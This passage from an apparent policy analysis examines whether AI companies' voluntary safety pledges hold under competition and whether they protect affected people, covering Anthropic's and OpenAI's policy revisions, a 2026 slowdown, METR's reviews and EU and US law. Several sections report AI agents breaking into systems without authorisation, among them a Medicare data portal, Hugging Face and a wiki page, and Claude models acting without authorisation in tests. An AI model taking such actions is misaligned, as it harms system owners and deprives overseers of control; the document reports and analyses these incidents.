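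The speed of AI development is another difficulty. Responsible Care companies renew their certificates every three years, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period. Auditors could instead certify a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models, but chemical companies' certified procedures didn't reliably produce cleaner plants. Auditors would learn more by testing the models directly, but they would have to keep revising their tests. The main studies of the 2005 certification rule also took more than a decade to appear, in 2018 and 2019, and evidence that slow would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release an AI model.

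Outsiders also have much less to measure in AI. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made companies report their toxic emissions, including companies that had never joined. They warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". AI has no comparable record of discrimination, security failures or dangerous behaviour before and after companies signed. Outsiders may be unable to count some harms at all, since a person whom a model unfairly rejects may never find out.

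The internet industry, which is the most obviously similar to AI, also lacks this kind of evidence. Griffin (2023), writing as a vice president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* that decades of experience show that internet companies ignore rules they write for themselves. That may be a fair summary of their record, but Griffin doesn't compare companies that made promises with companies that didn't.

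The 2026 Accord allows a limited comparison because Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign it. If someone recorded now which companies have external auditors and how often outsiders test their models, researchers could check in a year or two whether the six signatories had changed more than these two. With so few companies, the result could only be suggestive, and the Accord might also influence Amazon and Microsoft. It would still be better evidence of the pledge's effect than another set of scores for signatories alone.

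## Whether AI pledges hold when they become costly

Most promises by AI companies are easy to keep, such as publishing a report, running a bounty scheme or joining a forum. A promise to hold back a model until it is safe can be much harder to keep, because a rival may release its own model in the meantime.

### Why a rival matters

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised to spend three months on extra safety tests before releasing a new model. The table gives invented profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with A's first.

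| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A releases | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B waits, A earns 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 6 by releasing and 2 by waiting. A therefore earns more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and earn 6 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had kept their pledge.

Suppose that a company that breaks its promise also suffers a loss, perhaps because engineers resign or customers leave. If the loss is 1, both companies still release. If it is 5, both wait, whatever each expects the other to do. If it is 3, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A expects B to wait, A also waits, because waiting gives it 10 and releasing gives it 9. If A expects B to release, A also releases, because releasing gives it 3 and waiting gives it 2. In that middle range, each company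 keeps its promise only if it trusts the other to do the same, and neither can easily see what is happening inside the other.

Competitive pressure is real, and companies cite it when they weaken their promises. Wagman (2026) argues in *The Pope and Anthropic agree* that a company that slows down alone hasn't made the world safer and "has simply lost ground". This overstates the point, because the company has at least not released a dangerous model of its own, and a disaster could cost it far more than three months of sales.

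Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In the example, this would raise the profit from waiting. But his claim is one executive's impression, and a company can take an interest in a practice without giving up a release for it.

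### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023 Google promised the White House a public report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks later.

Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental", according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025).

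The critics are right to reject Google's label, because the public was already using the model. But the White House text sets no deadline for publishing the report after a release, so Google could argue that it was late without having broken that promise. Google didn't blame competition for the delay. Still, a model card takes little work to write, and waiting for it would have delayed the release by three weeks while competition was close.

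### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote an exception into its Preparedness Framework before it needed one. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the company rated the remaining risk as medium or lower. The April 2025 version replaced those ratings with two capability thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. OpenAI promised adequate safeguards before deploying a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

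OpenAI also reserved the right to lower these requirements if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

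OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This argument makes some sense for misuse, since an attacker could switch to the unguarded model. It makes much less sense for a model that might act against its developer's intentions, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's any safer.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new version came out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it leaves open how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The conditions in the clause are better than nothing, especially the public announcement, which outsiders could check. But OpenAI judges the other conditions itself, and it could stay "more protective" than a company with no safeguards by doing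 very little.

### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to wording quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

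The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the later changes to the policy. The table lists the main ones that loosened it.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three; no fixed list of tests | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the methods |
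| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse is likelier through jailbreaks |
| February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to pause | A company that paused alone could leave the world less safe |
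| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Some of the information is too sensitive to share widely |

Anthropic's February rewrite also added a requirement to publish regular Risk Reports. In April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

The original policy had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution, it says, without being sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It also says the cost was reasonable, so this wasn't a hard test of the policy.

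When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it admitted that parts of its plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it said the tests were too ambiguous to convince anyone and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models, citing the research organisation RAND, which had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

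Anthropic still promises in its new policy to delay some models, but the promises depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their containment.

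Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. In the two-company example, Anthropic now promises to wait when B has nothing to release or is also waiting, which is when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, confirm that Anthropic's old policy contained a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. But he also credits Anthropic with honesty, since breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later.

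Anthropic wrote in the new policy that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers carried on. So nobody knows whether it would have kept the old promise, but the rewrite shows that Anthropic no longer expected to keep it, or no longer thought it should.

### The slowdown of 2026

The companies began slowing down before they pledged to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy, and its largest planned run remained on hold. The company said its main reasons were its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

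OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

OpenAI's slowdown is probably the best evidence so far that a company will keep a costly pledge. Its framework called for extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI cited that threshold when it slowed down. However, after the attack, OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to improve security. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, it had not yet done so, although Astra had possibly reached that level already.

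Anthropic paused some of its training too, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither company stopped all development. Because both slowed at about the same time, neither had to find out what it would lose by pausing while the other continued.

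In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. He set out three steps, but Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The other two require agreements among companies and governments. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

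OpenAI's later actions were partly encouraging. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it held back one version rather than the whole line. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing.

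A promise to slow down is very hard to check, because outsiders don't know how fast the company would have moved otherwise. The promise about evaluators is easier to check, and Anthropic acted on it within five weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown on the leader's terms could protect its lead, which is a good reason for someone else to set the terms.

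Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal obstacle. Four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver from the US government, and Constantin notes that Europe has no equivalent body to ask for one.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a formal arrangement of this kind. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too. In the two-company example, this would give each company a reason to trust the other, but it would also expose both to the risk of an antitrust suit.

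### Telling people about incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

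It isn't clear that the delay broke any pledge. In 2023 OpenAI promised to share information about risks with governments, but the pledge sets no deadline and doesn't mention notifying a system's owner when a model has entered it. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends partly on when it learned of the breach, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Either way, a government that didn't know about the breach couldn't investigate it or warn anyone affected.

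The record on other incidents is mixed. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. Anthropic, by contrast, searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for incidents and on 30 July reported three cases of unauthorised access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company added a fourth case that the first search had missed and said it had notified everyone affected. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

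The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic disclosed it about eight months later, mostly because it hadn't noticed the incident sooner. Anthropic found the transcripts while assembling material for METR, which suggests that preparing for outside review can reveal problems before the reviewers start work.

Publishing such incidents exposes a company to lawsuits and regulation, so the voluntary disclosures count in the companies' favour. But a company that discloses many incidents may be looking harder than one that discloses few, so the number published is weak evidence of whose models behave best.

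### Letting reviewers in

METR's October review illustrates what an outside reviewer can and can't do under a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic had concluded in its August Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

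They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it let METR publish these findings without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is much better evidence of openness than a favourable review would have been. However, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that the company announced that month.

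The veto also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own policy, which lets external reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. But the veto may not have broken the policy, because the policy requires external reviews only in certain circumstances, and Anthropic said in February that its models didn't yet need them.

By November METR had much better access but less freedom to share what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sound reason, since helping rivals move faster would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But it means competition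 limits what the public can check, as well as how long a company will wait.

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Because of this ambiguity, which Anthropic had described in February, a company judging its own models can honestly give itself the benefit of the doubt each time.

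### When revising a pledge is learning

Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their safety policies, but that doesn't by itself count against them. A company should revise a policy that turns out to be wrong, since running obsolete tests to honour a promise would make no one safer.

The reason for a change helps show whether a company is learning or retreating. If it has learned that a danger is smaller than it thought, or that a different test measures the danger better, it can relax a requirement without accepting more risk. If it relaxes the requirement because competitors won't follow, the danger is as large as before, and only the company's willingness to keep the requirement has changed. By this standard, Anthropic's 2024 change to its testing schedule looks like learning, while its 2026 decision on pausing and OpenAI's clause on rivals look like retreats, even if both companies are right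 that restraint by one developer achieves little.

In the same month that Anthropic first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, it exempted sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard must protect against. Its argument for the exemption may be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company had less to gain from it.

The hardest case is Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors hold overall progress steady. It said the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't indicate. That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but the change also makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic made the change a week before the mid-July date to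 which METR's finding applies.

When a company loosens a requirement, an outsider can't tell from the text alone whether the change was justified. It would help if companies said in advance what evidence would justify loosening a requirement, and if someone without a stake in the next release had to approve the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose agreement isn't required.

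## Whether pledges protect people's rights

When a developer loosens its safety policy, the people its models affect have no say in the change, and many don't know which model affected them. CAIDP's first two claims concern these people. It says that companies look after their own products but fall short on governance and rights more broadly.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that a right, in the strict sense, always comes with somebody else's duty. So one can ask of any promise who can invoke it, against whom, and what they get if they succeed. A driver injured by a defective car has a right against the carmaker, and a court can award damages. A carmaker's promise to crash-test its cars is a promise about a product, and the driver can't insist on the tests, even though they may well prevent more injuries than lawsuits do.

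Suppose a woman with ten years' experience applies to manage a warehouse. The employer screens applications with a vendor's software, which is built on a model from a company that signed the 2023 commitments. The software ranks her below the cut-off because she spent two years out of work raising a child. Nobody at the three companies meant to exclude mothers, and she receives only a short rejection email. She would want an explanation, a review by a person and, if the screening was unlawful, compensation or the job.

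### What the 2023 commitments would give her

| Commitment | Possible benefit to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The developer might find and fix the bias before release, since discrimination is on the list of risks to test for. |
| Sharing information | Other companies might learn of the flaw. She wouldn't. |
| Securing model weights | None. |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | A researcher might report the bias, if the scheme covers it. She has no access to the software and couldn't easily demonstrate it herself. |
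| Watermarking | None. It covers sound and images, not rankings of applicants. |
| Public reports | The vendor or employer could read about the model's effects on fairness and the uses its developer considers inappropriate. |
| Research on risks to society | Later models might treat people like her more fairly. |
| Social challenges and education | Perhaps a training course. |

None of the eight pledges gives a rejected job applicant anyone to complain to or obliges anyone to answer her. The most useful are the pledges to red-team models and publish reports on them, but both apply only to models more powerful than those already available, and a vendor doesn't need such a model to sort job applications. Red-teamers also test the model, whereas the applicant's result depends partly on the vendor's instructions and the employer's cut-off. A developer could check its model thoroughly for stereotypes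 about mothers and still miss a vendor's instruction to mark down applicants with gaps in employment.

Some developers try to control what their customers build. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. This counts against the strictest version of CAIDP's first claim, that companies' good practice stops at their own products. But the rule is a term of OpenAI's agreement with its customers. If a customer ignores it, OpenAI can cut off that customer's access, but a job applicant can't make OpenAI do so.

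### The promise on bias, privacy and children

The best reply to CAIDP is the seventh commitment, which covers bias, discrimination, privacy and children, but the strongest language on these subjects appears outside the commitment. The White House wrote in its introduction to the July text that earning trust means "ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination". According to the accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" these dangers.

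In the numbered commitment, the companies promise to "prioritize research" on risks such as bias. They also "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks. Someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably conclude that the companies had promised less biased products, but the commitment is mainly to study bias. Ee and O'Brien noticed a similar imbalance in the document as a whole, which emphasizes national security, whereas other frameworks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, treat privacy and fairness alongside it.

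A company can always claim to have kept this promise, because the text doesn't say what the research should take priority over or how much money or staff would be enough.

Wang and colleagues scored the companies on the seventh commitment using four yes-or-no questions, all taken from the sentence that begins "Companies commit generally". None covers bias or discrimination, although both are in the commitment's title. Adobe researches fairness in AI, which fits the title, but it got no credit because the question was about safety research and the scorers didn't count fairness as safety. Ten of the sixteen companies passed the privacy question. Amazon passed with published research on subjects such as generating text privately, from which a customer can learn little about how Amazon handles their data.

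Eleven companies received passing marks for protecting children, including Meta, even though encryption hides child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms. Wang and colleagues point out that "protecting children" could mean stopping a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, which are very different tasks.

Meta's encryption also protects its users' privacy, and the same sentence commits the companies to advancing privacy. A company could therefore claim to keep the seventh commitment whether it encrypted every message or scanned every message. The commitment includes no rule for which aim takes priority.

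Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general mean anything. This one probably isn't a meaningful way to judge companies. It might still help a trust and safety team argue for a bigger budget, but outsiders would find that effect hard to see.

Pledges can be more precise. Wang and colleagues rate the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse more highly, which set different tasks for different companies, including Meta and Microsoft, based on their services. Even so, a law on the same subject protects victims better. Under the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, a person can demand that a platform remove intimate images of them published without their consent, and the platform must comply within 48 hours.

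### What the 2026 Accord would give her

The Accord, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), doesn't address discrimination, privacy or redress, either in its four layers or in the surrounding passages. Read generously, it leaves some room for them. Companies are to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which is an open list, and a model's alignment could include treating people fairly. A signatory could therefore include bias in hiring among its controls, but the Accord doesn't require it.

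Suppose the developer of the applicant's model includes only the areas on the list. In the first layer, it monitors for hacking and weapons risks. In the second, an internal team confirms that this monitoring works. The external auditor in the third layer could then truthfully report that all the controls work, even though nobody had checked how the model ranks mothers. The board committee in the fourth layer hears from the company's teams and the auditors, not from job applicants. If the teams, auditors or committee did find the bias, the company would be expected to fix it, which might improve the next version of the model but wouldn't reopen her application.

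The signatories write that the four layers will give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". This is the wrong test for the applicant, because software that marks down gaps in employment may be doing what its vendor intended.

The Accord followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, so it would be unfair to judge it as employment law. The omission matters if politicians treat the Accord as an answer to the harms of AI in general. CAIDP's second claim is correct on the wording of both White House texts, because neither gives an affected person anything to invoke.

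### European law gives more, but later

If the applicant lived in the European Union, she would have a better claim on paper. The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Under Article 86, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), a person can demand an explanation of a decision based on such software's output if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wouldn't get her the job, but she might learn that the gap in her employment counted against her, which she would need to know for a discrimination claim.

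She would first have to know that the employer had used such software. Another provision, Article 26(11), requires employers to tell applicants.

These protections have been delayed. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but in July EU legislators postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027, sixteen months later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists the duty to inform people among the provisions the amendment affects.

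It is debatable whether the right to an explanation is delayed as well. Article 86 isn't in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and most of the Act's other rules began to apply in August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and an employer could argue that it means little until the rules for those systems apply. For now, an applicant may have a right to an explanation even though the Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her that such a system was used.

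In a text published by the Council of the EU, the legislators explained the delay by saying that late preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The technical standards, for example, were due in April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

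The legislators also wanted to simplify compliance "without reducing the level of protection" for fundamental rights. The amendment may preserve the protection people will eventually get, but it reduces protection for anyone whom software rejects in the meantime. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time.

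According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the same amendment added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Unlike the seventh commitment's promise to protect children, it identifies something that a company may not do.

The Act's best-known tool for protecting rights is the requirement that some organisations assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance, so a private warehouse company would normally be exempt.

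The applicant might do better under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It restricts significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, and where it allows them, it usually lets the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention. An employer might not avoid these rules by showing that a recruiter had looked at the ranking. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning could apply to a ranking that a recruiter simply follows.

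### A treaty that binds governments

CAIDP's preferred international instrument is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the treaty in May 2024. Countries that join must make effective remedies available when AI systems violate human rights and let people complain to a competent authority.

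Her claim under the treaty would be indirect, because the treaty binds governments rather than companies. It applies fully to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other suitable measures. The European Union and the United States both signed in September 2024, but signing doesn't give anyone a remedy. Governments also have to ratify the treaty, as CAIDP is urging them to do, and she would then depend on the national laws they passed to carry it out.

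### American law depends on what she can find out

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives workers and job applicants a right against discrimination by employers, whatever technology the employers use. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), stresses in the collection by Akinwumi and colleagues that AI tools must comply with existing federal and state law.

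The applicant can challenge a particular practice by showing that it disproportionately excludes women, even if she can't prove that anyone intended it to. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If she wins, a court can order the employer to hire her and pay lost wages.

A woman rejected for a job after software ranked her would have difficulty finding evidence of discrimination. Suppose the software passes 60 of every 100 men and 36 of every 100 women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's, well below the four-fifths threshold that American agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. But she sees only her own rejection, while the employer and the vendor hold the records that show the pattern. She has little reason to ask for them if she doesn't know that software ranked her.

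Even the employer may be unable to explain how the software ranked an applicant. Burrows thinks vendors are unlikely to reveal many proprietary details, but still advises employers to ask questions, test the software on their own data, and monitor its effects after they start using it. A developer's public report on bias would give the applicant no right, but it might help her lawyer know what to look for.

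She would also get less federal help than she once might have. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending ones. She can still sue, but without the agency's investigators she would have to find the evidence herself.

Some state and city laws make it easier for job applicants to learn that an employer uses AI. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify candidates. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring, and forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect. Privacy rights also vary by state. An applicant in California can ask a large employer what personal data it holds about her, but many Americans have no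 comparable right.

People can sometimes bring a claim against the company that supplied the software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated. Suing the developer of an underlying model would probably be harder, because the developer is one step further from the decision than Workday was.

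### Who acts when people are harmed

The chatbot disputes of late 2026 show that injured people turn to the courts. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

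A court may reject these allegations. But OpenAI had signed both White House texts and ranked first in the assessment of the 2023 commitments, where it got credit for protecting children. Neither the pledges nor the assessment gave the families anywhere to take a complaint, so they had to rely on state officials, who choose which cases to bring, or hire their own lawyers.

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented companions, signed neither of the White House texts. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and it announced bankruptcy on 12 October. Its users' conversations, many of them presumably intimate, then became an asset for sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports the states' objection to the sale.

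In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, though a court still has to approve the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that adult users' data will go to the new owner with the platform, but that the accounts and data of under-18s will not. It isn't clear how much the states' objection influenced that exclusion.

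A pledge would have given users little protection here, even if Character.AI had signed one. A general promise to advance privacy doesn't obviously bind a buyer of the company, whereas a court can attach conditions to the sale. American bankruptcy law also restricts sales of personal information that would break a company's own privacy policy. That policy is also more specific than any of the pledges, so it may protect users better than a promise to the White House.

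### How much safer products can do

Developers don't control every use of their models, and in the September 2023 text the White House recognised that companies' responsibilities differ "depending on their roles". European and American employment rules mostly reflect this by placing the main duties on the employer. But if many employers buy software built on the same model, the same flaw could shut the same applicant out of one job after another. No single employer would see the whole pattern, but the developer could at least test for the flaw.

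Existing law gives a job applicant a right against the employer, but she often lacks the information to use it. A pledge could help her get that information without creating any new right. For example, developers could promise to supply their models for hiring software only to vendors that agree to tell applicants about the software and keep records of how it ranks men and women. Neither White House text contains a promise like this.

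The strongest reply is that safer products protect people who never complain. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 2,000 women because of employment gaps. If the developer halves that number before release, 1,000 women avoid rejection without having to complain. If instead one in 50 complains and every complaint succeeds, 40 women benefit. These figures are invented, but most people rejected this way probably never find out why, so prevention could easily help more of them than redress does.

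The comparison somewhat understates the value of rights, because one successful lawsuit can make an employer change its software for everyone, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives vendors a reason to look for bias. The fix also leaves the other 1,000 women with nothing. It is also unclear how much bias the signatories' testing removes, since most of them got no credit for reporting their models' effects on society.

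## Claims about AI capabilities that lack evidence

CAIDP's third claim, which concerns buyers, is that many companies make unsubstantiated claims about their products. In 2024, Hickok gave the example of claims that AI products can surpass human intelligence, but named no company and cited no advertisement. Testing the accusation therefore requires checking what companies have said and what evidence they had at the time.

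### Four kinds of statement

How much evidence a statement needs depends on what sort of statement it is.

| Kind of statement | Real example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable product claim | Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. | A test, run before the advertisement, on the kinds of text that customers would check |
| Benchmark result | Google reported in December 2023 that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. | The score, the method, and comparisons that use the same method |
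| Forecast | Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. | An honest belief and stated reasons; nobody can prove it in advance |
| Puffery (praise too vague to check) | Apple introduced its AI features as "AI for the rest of us". | None |

Workado's accuracy claim for its AI-text detector shows how a precise number can mislead. In 2025 the FTC alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing, little better than chance. The underlying model worked properly only on academic text, but Workado sold the detector for many other kinds of writing.

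Companies can also shift from a forecast about AI in general to a claim about their own product. Even a forecast can expose a seller to action by the FTC. The FTC (1983) explains in its policy statement on deception that it can act on a stated opinion if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, or if the audience would reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but it rejected a puffery defence from a company that called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". The company had surrounded the phrase with grossly exaggerated claims, and the FTC thought the phrase made them more believable. By the same logic, calling a chatbot a genius may be misleading next to a chart of exam scores, even if it may be harmless on a billboard.

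### How American law tests a claim

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC follows three steps to decide whether an advertisement is deceptive. One example is DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to "the world's first robot lawyer".

1. The seller must have said something, or left something out, that is likely to mislead. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone actually fell for it. DoNotPay told customers they could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time".
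2. The FTC considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim, or a reasonable member of the group the seller was targeting. It won't punish a baker because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people could understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could reasonably expect DoNotPay's documents to hold up in court.
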